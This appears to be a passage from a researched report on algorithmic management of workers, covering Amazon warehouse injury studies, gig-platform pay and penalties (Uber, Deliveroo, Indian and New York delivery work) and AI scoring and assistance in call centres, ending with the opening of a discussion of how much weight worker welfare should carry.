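Around 2021, a second internal study, Project Elderwand, examined how often a picker in a robotic warehouse could repeat the same movement before the load on the lower back became too great. The Senate HELP Committee reports that the study set an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker made 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

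The Elderwand team estimated that limiting picks to 1,940, down from 2,398, would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The team also found that every 100 extra picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If that is a relative increase, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3% to 4%. The two estimates may cover different kinds of injury, but a company comparing the benefit with the lost output would need to know which to use.

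Elderwand proposed to enforce the limit with software Amazon already had, which suggested a 30-second pause each hour to stretch or breathe. Under the proposal, the software would track each worker's pace and stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast until they had taken a break. The team planned a first trial to find out how much this would disrupt operations. The trial would include too few workers to measure any effect on injuries.

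Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective, and a company witness in the Washington case testified that, for technical reasons, the software could not enforce the limit. That is a reason to reject the software, but fewer repetitions might still protect workers' backs. Amazon could also have lowered the rates it expected. Pickers in robotic warehouses later told Senate staff about expected rates of 350 an hour or more, over 60% above Elderwand's limit. Amazon kept the optional pauses, although they had not reduced reportable musculoskeletal disorders, according to an internal document.

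### What robots changed

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injuries at more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that severe injuries were 40% lower with robots, while less serious injuries rose sharply. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries.

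An earlier version of the study, which Gutelius and Pinto summarise, also found more sprains and strains in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sales. Burtch and colleagues attributed this to a faster pace and less varied tasks. When robots bring shelves to pickers, the pickers walk much less and lose the break that walking gave them from reaching and lifting.

Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses got robots, so a simple comparison between buildings could reflect other differences, such as the goods they handle. The busy periods are more informative about pace. Amazon chooses its sale dates for commercial reasons, so a rise in injuries can't cause the rush, though longer hours and new staff could also contribute to the strain. A company should measure both severe and minor injuries, because robots would look like a clear success for safety if its software counted only severe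 ones.

### How workers respond to the rate

Workers also find ways around the system. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, from 16 warehouses in 12 states, described several "tricks". A picker with a widely scattered route can log out for five minutes, wait for the system to give the route to someone else, and log back in to get a better one. Someone shelving ten copies of a book can scan one copy ten times and put them all away together. Others print barcodes and scan them in one place, or ask a neighbour to scan an item for them so that a short break doesn't register as idle time.

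Some of these tricks save walking or give workers a little rest, but the first leaves a colleague with the harder route. They also distort the data by inflating rates, which could raise the standard for everyone, including people who don't use the tricks, if Amazon bases its expectations on what workers at a site achieve. Managers can also excuse idle time after hearing an explanation, and some interviewees said that managers edited hours to improve their own results. A worker's record can therefore depend on how well they get along with their manager.

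Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to what the sociologist Michael Burawoy called work games. The factory workers he studied treated beating a quota as a game, which made dull work more bearable but also increased the employer's output. Amazon has installed computer games that reward speed at many workstations. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's software for checking on slow workers includes a claim that people who play become 20% more productive over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster.

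The interviewees came from online forums, and most were in their twenties. The researchers had no direct access to the warehouses. Their study explains how workers adapt to the rate, but not how many use tricks or whether the tricks prevent injuries.

Some workers prefer an algorithm to a manager. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 field experiment with 50 hourly paid pickers at an Alibaba warehouse in China. Half received their lists of items from a manager and half got theirs by scanning a barcode, but an algorithm had produced the lists for both groups. Those who believed an algorithm set their work were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workload, time of day and the workers' characteristics. They also considered the process fairer, and a second field experiment had similar results.

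Because the researchers controlled how workers received their lists, the experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey. But it isolates the effect of believing that an algorithm assigns the work, and didn't test what happens when software raises a target or issues a warning. The results concern speed and fairness, not injury. A picker who works faster because the system seems fair still repeats the same movements more often, and two weeks would be too short to reveal most of the strain that builds up as a result.

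## Dispatch, pay and deactivation in gig work

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms usually pay by the job, so workers earn less when orders run low, whereas a warehouse picker on an hourly wage still gets paid. Platform workers also cover the cost of their bike or car, and often of an injury.

### From an order to a closed account

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software offers the delivery to a logged-in worker near the restaurant. Accepting or rejecting the job is generally the worker's only contact with the company, according to *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management* (Vignola, Baron and colleagues, 2023). This kind of dispatch software is meant to match supply with demand so that customers don't wait long, but it doesn't count the time workers spend waiting without pay. When more workers are logged in, customers wait less but each worker waits longer between jobs.

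The software also sets the price of each job, either at a fixed rate per mile and minute or separately for each trip, based on the place, the hour and the chance that someone will cancel. Many platforms add bonuses for busy periods or for completing a set number of jobs. A pricing program can attract enough workers at the lowest cost without accounting for whether they can predict next week's income or how much risk they face on the road. Demand for delivered food rises in bad weather, so a bonus that responds to demand draws cyclists out when the roads are more dangerous.

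Platforms then score workers on measures such as acceptance rate, punctuality and customer ratings, usually without considering the reasons for a worker's score. Vignola and colleagues cite evidence that a platform may punish workers who repeatedly decline orders, even if they decline one because it seems unsafe. Workers who fall ill can lose that day's earnings and also receive a lower score, which reduces their access to later work.

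Platforms can deactivate workers by suspending or permanently closing their accounts. They may do this because of a low score, a failed identity check or a customer's complaint. A rule that counts complaints leaves out the worker's loss of livelihood and the possibility that someone else was at fault. Dutch court cases against Uber and Ola dealt in part with how much a human must be involved in such decisions.

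### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to calculate UK fares from the time and distance of the trip and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid and bars them from asking.

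For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) obtained Uber drivers' records using data protection law, which entitles people in the UK to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on drivers' behalf. Uber typically returned 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no trip number linking a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp. The resulting dataset covers over 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. A group of 15 drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

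A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Uber pays only for the time between accepting a job and dropping off the passenger. On the tribunal's definition, average pay fell 14%, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. On Uber's definition, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. The figures are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract fuel, insurance or other vehicle costs.

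The gap between the two declines comes from unpaid waiting. Dividing one hourly figure by the other implies that drivers spent roughly 60% of their logged-in time on jobs in the first year and 53% in the second. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. A pay metric that counts only time on the job would miss most of the fall in drivers' earnings.

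The averages also hide differences between drivers. Of the 114 with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand.

Uber says its share of fares has remained stable. The mean is still 25%, but the median has risen to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares, which lets it earn more without raising its average percentage. In an invented example, one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. A 25% cut of each fare gives Uber £12.50. If it instead takes 15% of the smaller fare and 35% of the larger one, its average percentage is still 25%, but it gets £15.50. In the real data, the average amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47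 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024.

Binns and colleagues measured how predictable pay was by training a statistical model on one year's trips and testing how well it predicted pay for the next year's. The model used over 60 facts about each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored it with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips in 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips in 2023, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well may suddenly have become useless. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new prices did follow a pattern. Drivers could perhaps learn it in time, although most would have far fewer than the study's 1.5 million trips to learn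 from.

The wider spread in Uber's share is directly attributable to dynamic pricing, because the old system fixed that share. Changes in pay, waiting and predictability can't be directly attributed to it, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers in the study blamed a wave of recruitment for the longer waits. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people with complaints about Uber may have been more willing to hand over their data.

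### Bonuses and penalties in India

Records like these would help settle a dispute about bonuses in India. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and Bengaluru, and 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. They heard from the second group that workers believe platforms deliberately slow down orders as workers approach a bonus threshold.

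This is a perception, and the study had no dispatch records to test it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a platform that pays a bonus for the twentieth delivery would save money if a worker stopped at nineteen. But workers may often get close to the threshold late in a shift, after the lunch or dinner rush, and a 15-minute wait is more memorable when a bonus depends on it. A researcher with those records could compare workers one order short of the bonus with workers far from it who were waiting in the same area at the same time. If the first group consistently waited longer, the workers' explanation would become much more likely.

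Most interviewees thought that people rather than software decided who got which order, naming supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". Even if they were wrong, their belief shows how little workers can find out about their pay. Interviewees also objected to penalties that ignored circumstances. One platform recorded a late start after five minutes, whatever the traffic. A driver said that a driver-hire service deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused it. Another interviewee described a food courier who lost 3,200 rupees, possibly a large part of a week's income, over a single complaint.

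Workers relied on chat support more than on any other feature of the app. It worked well for urgent problems during a delivery, such as reaching a customer, but poorly for disputes about pay, penalties and closed accounts. Workers wanted to speak to a person and get an answer within a fixed time.

The interviews are useful for identifying which facts a penalty rule omits, such as traffic or who caused a crash. They can't establish how common any of these practices are, because sixteen workers are too few and the accounts from executives and advocates are often second-hand.

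### Road risk in New York

In New York, the better-documented harm is physical. Vignola and colleagues reviewed research on how app management could affect the health of food and grocery delivery workers, drawing much of their local evidence from the city. According to their review, pay per delivery and penalties for lateness encourage workers to speed, run red lights and skip meals or toilet breaks. Unpredictable income leads to longer hours and more fatigue. Worry about ratings is associated with stress, poor sleep and symptoms of depression. Because they work alone, workers also have few chances to learn safe habits from colleagues.

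Income was low as well as unpredictable. A city survey found that restaurant delivery workers earned $4.03 an hour after expenses, or $11.12 with tips. At a public hearing in 2022, workers said that their good earnings in the first months had depended on temporary incentives, and that they later had to work 12-hour shifts to earn the same amount. The city has since introduced a minimum hourly rate of $17.96.

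Most of the studies in the review were small and relied on interviews, and few measured health directly. The review also did not choose studies systematically, so it may have missed some that found no harm. It makes a plausible case that app management damages health but does not estimate how much.

Several of the same researchers later worked on *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of injuries. It analysed a 2022 city survey of 1,650 people then working for delivery apps. About 22% had at some point been injured in an assault, or injured on the job seriously enough to need medical care, miss work or lose consciousness. About 21% had been physically assaulted, whether or not they were injured. Among those whose main or only job was app delivery, 28% had been injured, compared with 10% of those who did it on the side.

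Part of this difference comes from who does the work and how. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity, language and time in the job, injury was still 2.4 times as common among workers who depended on the apps. Accounting for vehicle type reduced this to 2.0, because these workers used e-bikes and mopeds more often, and accounting for weekly hours reduced it to 1.6. Laskaris and colleagues suggest that the rest could reflect lower earnings, more intense work or greater risk-taking. It could also reflect exposure that the survey measured only roughly, because it covered injuries over a worker's whole time on the apps and recorded hours in only three bands.

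The survey did not measure how apps manage workers, so it can't separate the software's effect from the ordinary danger of cycling in New York. Nevin Cohen, one of the researchers, said in CUNY SPH's *Study reveals higher injury and assault rates* (2024) that management by algorithm "likely" makes the work riskier, but he called for more research into how.

The companies' financial incentive is clearer. Delivery workers in New York lack workers' compensation, according to Documented's *Delivery Worker Union Leader Injured on the Job* (2026), so the platform pays for less of the harm. In the pace example, that would mean a lower w. California took a step in the other direction in 2025 by requiring food delivery apps to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance for accidents involving a worker.

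### Deliveroo's penalty for missed shifts

The clearest case of a judge treating an omitted variable as unlawful comes from Italy. Three unions sued Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary in December 2019 over the system riders used to book work sessions, and a labour judge in Bologna ruled for them on 31 December 2020. The written order, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), sets out the unions' account of how the system worked.

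Deliveroo gave each rider a score for "reliability" and "participation". Booking for the following week's sessions opened every Monday at 11:00 for the riders with the best scores, at 15:00 for a second group and at 17:00 for a third, by which time many sessions were full. The software deducted points from riders who cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice or failed to log in within the delivery zone in the first 15 minutes of a session, regardless of their reason.

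Two riders might miss the same Friday evening session, one because of a fever and the other to go to a party. Their records look the same, so their scores fall by the same amount. Both may drop from the 11:00 group to the 15:00 group and find fewer sessions left. The sick rider has lost Friday's pay and risks losing some of next week's.

The judge objected to this equal treatment. In the passage quoted by Fassina, a commentator on the case, the judge said the system treated riders who were absent for trivial reasons the same as those who were on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child. This pushed riders with protected reasons out of the priority group and reduced their future chances of work. The judge also said the platform could take off its "blindfold" whenever it wanted, meaning that Deliveroo could have built the system to consider reasons for absence.

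Deliveroo argued that riders could work without booking and were always free to stay away. It also said that they could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their statistics. It dropped the priority system on 2 November 2020, before the ruling, and asked the judge to close the case. The judge refused because the unions also wanted damages and a finding of discrimination. The court awarded them €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm and publicise the decision, according to IOE's *Italy*.

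People often call this the "Frank" ruling. Fava's legal commentary describes Frank as the algorithm that scheduled riders' sessions, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking scores. The name doesn't affect the legal point, but anyone examining such a platform needs to know which program controls access to work.

The court found indirect discrimination, which arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The unions therefore didn't have to show that Deliveroo meant to punish strikers or sick people. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, says the order declared the system "potentially" discriminatory. This makes the ruling useful for audits, since a court can object to how a scoring rule works before anyone has counted the shifts that riders lost. The ruling therefore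 includes no estimate of how many sick riders the system harmed.

The ruling also depended on Italian law, which since 2019 has protected self-employed delivery riders against discrimination, including in their access to a platform, so the judge didn't need to decide whether they were employees. But discrimination law covers only certain reasons for an absence. A rider who stays home exhausted after several long days would probably have a harder case than one with a disability, and the law does little about low pay or long waits. The EU's broader Platform Work Directive still needs national laws to implement it, and Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) urged governments to pass them without delay.

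To fix a score like Deliveroo's, a platform could ask riders why they were absent and exclude protected absences, but riders would then have to disclose illnesses or strike activity. It could instead stop using the score to ration work, as Deliveroo did when it gave all riders the same access to bookings. That protects riders' privacy but removes a reward for turning up, and a platform has a legitimate interest in knowing whether enough riders will be working on a Friday night.

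### Flexibility, access and support

Many people want this kind of work. Vignola and colleagues note that flexible hours can improve wellbeing by letting people fit work around the rest of their lives, and that some workers are better off without a manager. Joining takes little more than a phone and a vehicle, which helps immigrants and others whom employers often turn away. One electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had looked for customers in person and handed out visiting cards without success. He then found enough work through a platform to support his family and pay off his debts.

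Platforms can also use their software to protect workers, such as by logging drivers off after a set number of hours. Competition provides some protection too. An industry interviewee told Kumar and Narayanan that workers leave platforms whose pay is low or unclear, since many already use several apps.

These benefits are real, but they depend on the worker having other options. A student who delivers meals twice a week can ignore a badly paid order or stay at home in a storm. Someone who needs the money for rent is formally just as free to do so, but is much less able to afford it. In the New York survey, two thirds of workers depended on delivery as their main or only job. Average satisfaction could therefore be high even while the workers most exposed to harm did badly.

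There is also evidence that treating workers well has benefits even when software controls them strictly. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 delivery, ride-hailing and logistics workers in India. The survey covered supportive practices such as training, fair pay and useful feedback, whether workers felt that they and the platform had mutual trust and obligations, and how closely the software controlled their work. The hypothesis was that supportive practices build trust, which improves both wellbeing and performance.

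They tested this with double machine learning, in which one model predicts each worker's trust from characteristics such as age, experience and platform, and another predicts their wellbeing from the same characteristics. The researchers subtract the predictions from the workers' actual answers and compare the differences. If workers who trust the platform more than predicted also have higher wellbeing than predicted, trust and wellbeing are linked in a way those characteristics don't explain. The method also lets the strength of the link vary freely with the level of control.

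Supportive practices were positively linked to wellbeing through trust, about equally strongly at every level of algorithmic control. The corresponding link to performance was weaker under moderate control (0.041) than where control was weakest (0.088) or strongest (0.092). Arunkumar and colleagues think that moderate control constrains workers without making the rules clear, whereas strong control works when the rules are transparent and workers can appeal. The survey can't confirm this explanation because its questions mainly measured the intensity of control rather than its clarity.

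The wellbeing result concerns the benefit of support at a given level of control, and does not show that tighter control is harmless. Wellbeing could fall steadily as control increases while training and fair pay continued to help by the same amount. Workers also answered all the questions in a single survey, so happier workers may have described both their platform and their own wellbeing more favourably. The result also depended on the method, since a conventional linear model gave a weakly negative link with wellbeing instead of a positive one. The study's simulations suggest that linear models can fail badly when the true relationship is curved, but only a study that follows workers through a change in support or control could show whether the change affects their wellbeing.

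## Monitoring and automated scoring in call centres

Conversation is most of the job in a call centre, and software can now score all of it. A delivery platform, by contrast, can record when a rider arrived but little about how the rider spoke to the customer. Call centres have timed their staff closely since at least the 1990s, but until recently a supervisor had to listen to a call to judge how well the agent handled it.

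### From a call to a score

The software first turns the recording into a transcript. It checks the transcript for required phrases and runs sentiment analysis, which estimates from the words, and sometimes the voice, whether each speaker is pleased or upset. The phone system adds timings, such as how long the caller was on hold. The best-known timing is average handling time, which usually covers the conversation and the notes the agent writes afterwards. A formula or a language model then turns all this into a score.

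Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, described one such system in 2024. Renzo Bahala, a trainee at the outsourcing company Concentrix in the Philippines, answered calls for a US credit card company. He said the software scored every call on his tone and pitch, the mood of the conversation, positive language, interruptions, time on hold and speed. He got a demerit if he stuttered or departed from the script. A manager sometimes checked the score. His base pay was fixed, but an agent who kept scoring badly could lose bonuses or the job.

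Newer systems use general-purpose language models. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a model that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call at a British firm whose clients are often recently bereaved. Managers receive pass and fail scores and use them partly to find ways for staff to sell more. Rose's *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (2026) reports that the Co-op rejected a whistleblower's description of the system as "oppressive and dystopian". The Co-op says the AI supports managers and makes no decisions, but managers can make every decision themselves and still base it on the score. Even a long checklist can omit the agent's welfare, including how draining it is to talk to grieving people for hours.

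Scores can also directly affect pay. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 UK call centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. The representatives said that sentiment-related metrics could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. EU law largely bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, but Britain has no AI-specific legislation.

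### When software scores every call

Scoring every call makes an agent's result depend less on luck. Suppose an agent takes 600 calls a month, and calls typically score 15 points above or below the agent's long-run average. If a supervisor listens to five calls at random, their average will typically be about 7 points off, while the average of all 600 will be off by less than 1 point. Pannini and Benassi also note that a complete record makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training that would fix them.

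Scoring more calls doesn't correct an error that affects every call. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one has an accent that lowers the score of every call by 5 points, whether a supervisor or the software does the scoring. If five calls a month were scored, that agent would have the lower average in about 70% of months, because luck often hides the penalty. If all 600 were scored, it would happen practically every month. The union representatives worried that the software might be sensitive to accents and might put neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. Managers and developers typically replied that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation since the software arrived, and they couldn't see the criteria. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) warns that organisations may audit such systems too little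 because people tend to assume that AI is unemotional and follows rules.

Full scoring also leaves agents less room for occasional errors and longer calls. If the agent makes a mistake in one call out of a hundred, they make six mistakes a month. A random sample of five calls would include one of them only about 5% of the time, whereas the software could log all six. At Bahala's previous employer, people checked only a random selection of calls, so a small slip or a long chat with a caller could go unnoticed. An agent who knows the software times every call has more reason to cut short a confused or lonely caller.

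Managers can use even a complete record selectively. In an interview with the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University, a researcher said that even top performers make mistakes, so an employer can produce evidence against anyone. The researcher added that arbitrators often don't recognise when an employer has singled someone out. Software that scores more calls gives employers more of this evidence.

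### Scores for things agents don't control

If a score includes the mood of the whole call, an angry caller can lower it before the agent has said anything. A bad line can lower it too. If the transcript misses a required sentence, the software may mark it as unsaid, and every question repeated because of the bad line adds to the handling time.

*Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) analysed answers from 2,100 US call centre workers represented by the Communications Workers of America. Around 80% said that customers often or frequently blamed them for something beyond their control, 86% reported technology that was too slow, and 80% reported frequent crashes or malfunctions.

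Differences in callers' moods even out over hundreds of calls if callers reach agents at random, but not for an agent who works on the complaints line. An agent with a poor connection at home also loses points every month. An employer could correct for some of this by comparing agents only with colleagues who take the same kind of call, and by measuring how the caller's mood changed during the call instead of how angry the caller was overall.

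Time-based metrics have similar faults. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at the telecoms company BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, 22 in the UK and 12 in Greece, in 2022 and early 2023. A BT agent described a metric called adherence, which measures how closely someone keeps to the day's schedule. Going on break at 10:01 instead of 10:00 lowers it, but an agent can't hang up on a caller when a break is due. Another agent knew nearly all the procedures by heart but still had to follow mandatory scripts, which made calls longer even though managers wanted them shorter.

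Such targets can harm the service as well as the agent, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of unmeasured tasks would predict. A BT worker recalled an older colleague who tended to listen to the customer before starting the paperwork, so his cases took longer, and the company eventually managed him out. Bahala steered callers towards words such as "perfect" and "great", which raise the score without necessarily solving the caller's problem.

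The interviewees didn't mainly blame the software. Many said their experience depended on the supervisor, since one might ignore a late break and another insist on the exact minute. Dencik and colleagues conclude that research on algorithmic management should focus less on the technology and more on managers, business models and workplace culture. Many of the BT interviewees were union members, partly because the researchers recruited through the union. All the interviews also predate the recent use of language models to score calls, but they still clearly show that the same metrics felt different under different managers.

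Considerate supervisors can help only to a limited extent, however. In the US survey, 68% of workers said their supervisor treated them with respect, yet over 70% considered the performance metrics unreasonable. A former or current supervisor at BT told Dencik and colleagues that the pressure came from directors, whose priorities changed every month. Detailed records also make strict management easier, because managers no longer have to time workers in person.

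### Monitoring, discipline and stress

In the US survey, about 70% of workers felt that employers used the data mainly for discipline, while around 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills. Of those surveyed, 77% reported high or very high stress, and 43% had suffered a repetitive strain injury. Stress was greatest among workers who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent formal discipline, unreasonable metrics and unfair pay. It was also higher among those whose variable pay depended on their individual performance, and lower among those who shared a team bonus.

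Only about 5% of the workforce answered the survey, and people under stress may have been more likely to respond. That could inflate the 77%, but it is a weaker explanation for why stress varied with how employers used the data. The answers date from December 2017, so they cover older forms of monitoring, including supervisors who listened in.

O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, studied 1,894 of these workers at six telecoms employers. They examined how emotional exhaustion, a central part of burnout, varied with whether workers believed that their employer used monitoring to develop their skills and whether they believed that the metrics were reasonable. They adjusted for differences between employers and for age, gender, education, young children at home and the length of calls.

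The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on developmental monitoring scored 0.23 lower on exhaustion. About 0.15 of this was a direct link, and about 0.08 was an indirect link through perceived fairness. Developmental monitoring went with a rise of 0.27 in perceived fairness, and each one-unit rise in fairness went with a fall of 0.29 in exhaustion. Fairness therefore had a stronger direct link to exhaustion than the purpose of the monitoring did. A firm that relabels its scores as coaching but keeps an impossible target is unlikely to get the full benefit.

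The link could also run the other way, because an exhausted agent may perform worse, receive more warnings and reasonably conclude that monitoring exists to punish people. There is some experimental evidence that working conditions cause strain, though it concerns speed and scripts rather than discipline. According to Doellgast and O'Brady's review of earlier research, people in a simulated call centre who had to serve customers quickly while keeping to a script had higher levels of a protein in their saliva that indicates chronic strain.

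### A tool that advises agents

AI in a call centre can also make the work easier. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered questions by text chat for a large US software company. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models monitored each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't.

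On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, and those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. They also seemed to learn from the assistant, because they stayed more productive than before during outages, when the suggestions stopped. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. An employer that scored agents on how closely they followed the suggestions would push its best agents towards slightly worse answers.

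Customers became more polite, judging by the sentiment of their messages, and asked for a manager less often. Fewer agents left, and the drop was mainly among newer ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these changes as improvements in the experience of work, though they measure it only indirectly. A new agent might stay because the job has become less stressful, or because better results reduce the risk of dismissal.

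The researchers also used sentiment analysis to measure how customers treated agents, whereas a call-scoring system may count a customer's hostility against the agent. In the US survey, 73% of workers with very high stress often or frequently experienced abuse from customers, compared with 27% of those with low stress. Employers could measure hostility in the same way and use it to decide who needs a break after a bad call.

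*Generative AI in Action* (2026) provides stronger evidence on productivity because it reports a randomised experiment. Customer service agents on Alibaba's e-commerce platform who received optional AI suggestions worked faster and got higher ratings. Ratings improved most for the agents who had been rated lowest. The experiment measured the service, so it can't show whether the agents were less tired.

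Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a South Korean trade union survey in which the average number of customer complaints that call centre workers dealt with each day rose from 8.55 to 10.08 after their employers introduced AI. Of the workers surveyed, 60.8% said conditions had got worse. One possible reason is that many complaints were about the AI systems; 63.1% of workers had received such complaints. An assistant that helps an agent answer a question may calm the customer, but when an automated service fails, a human agent may have to deal with the customer's anger.

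### Coaching and discipline

The assistant seems to help agents, while the scoring software seems to wear them down. Both monitor conversations, so monitoring alone doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the same information does less harm when it is used for coaching than for discipline. Agents can ignore bad advice from a coaching tool, but they can lose pay or their job over a wrong score in a disciplinary system.

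The most direct evidence comes from India, where agents at several companies described their software for *AI and Job Quality*, a study of frontline workers by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The software suggested solutions and warned agents when a call was becoming emotional. Some employers used the feedback only for coaching, while others used it in performance evaluations. Some let agents ignore the prompts, and others expected them to comply. Agents under both policies had seen the software give wrong recommendations, but those who could use their own judgement felt more in control of their work. Evaluations often left out the context of a call, which made the results seem arbitrary. Agents also said that automatic data entry had reduced strain on their eyes, wrists and hands.

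Bahala's AI "co-pilot" looked up callers' details and suggested replies, which he found helpful, but he described the scoring software as his boss. He used both tools in the same job, so differences between employers can't explain why he saw them differently.

The consequences attached to scores could explain much of the remaining strain on workers. In the US survey, the company with the lowest stress used less rigid and less punitive performance management, but it also gave workers better training and less reason to fear outsourcing. A firm that coaches its staff may be a better employer in many other ways. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also differs from call scoring in other ways besides its consequences, because it gave agents answers they needed and worked with text instead of voice. In a better test, one firm with one scoring system would randomly choose which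 teams' scores could affect pay and discipline. If exhaustion rose only in those teams, the consequences would be the likely cause.

The firm also has to decide what to do with the time a coaching tool saves. If an agent resolves 15% more problems an hour, work that used to fill an eight-hour shift takes about seven. The firm can leave some of the extra hour for breaks and longer conversations, or raise the target by 15% and leave none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not set out to study how firms use the time saved, but six workers in the Philippines and a representative of a workers' association told Rest of World that AI tools had made the work more demanding and that targets had risen since 2022.

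At his previous job, where no AI program monitored him, Bahala took at most 30 calls in an eight-hour shift. At Concentrix he took that many before lunch. At five to seven minutes each, 30 calls take two and a half to three and a half hours, which is most of a morning. He had changed employers, so the AI may not account for the whole increase. Another worker, who checked AI-generated data for Meta at the consulting firm Accenture, saw the time allowed for each item fall from 200 seconds to 170 within about two months. These accounts are too few to show how common such increases are, but they show that an agent can like an AI assistant and still end up with a harder job. To protect agents, an employer would have to limit workload targets as well as the use of scores.

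### Challenging the software's judgement

Workers also care whether they can contest a score. Pannini and Benassi found that in some call centres agents could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this was difficult. Agents appeared less negative about sentiment analysis where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct mistakes. But many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring worked, and a manager who simply approves the software's result won't correct its mistakes.

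A study of Wikipedia shows how objections can improve the software itself as well as individual results. Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues examined the introduction of ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism from articles, in 2010. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) reports that they analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders over whether to approve the bot. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it could also overrule human editors. Editors objected, and although they couldn't change the program, they could appeal to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

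Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who argued in public without risking wages. Call centre agents usually have much less influence. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted workers only after deciding to adopt AI. Many workers may not know that they can object. The UK's Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its telecoms and finance members in 2024. According to CWU's *T&FS*, 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and their ability to challenge it, and 95% had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

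## How much weight worker welfare is owed, and how to measure it

An appeal can correct a score based on factual errors. But sometimes people agree on the facts and disagree about how much a worker's rest should count against output.

Suppose a scheduling program is one packer short for a Saturday shift, and the only person not already working has just finished six ten-hour days. Suppose also that the extra output is worth $300 and the wage is $160, so the firm would gain $140, while the shift would do the packer $400 of harm through exhaustion and a higher risk of injury. The wage cancels out of the total because the packer gains what the firm pays, so the shift leaves the two of them $100 worse off. A program that counts only profit will still call the packer in. It would do so even if the firm paid for a fifth of the harm, roughly the share British employers bear, because the firm would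 still gain $60.

### Only what the law requires

One view is that a program that manages workers serves the employer and owes workers only what the law requires. If the law guarantees a day off after six days of work, the program doesn't call a packer in on the seventh day, but without such a law it does. The argument for leaving further protections to legislators is that they answer to voters, unlike software vendors, and that their laws also bind a firm's competitors.

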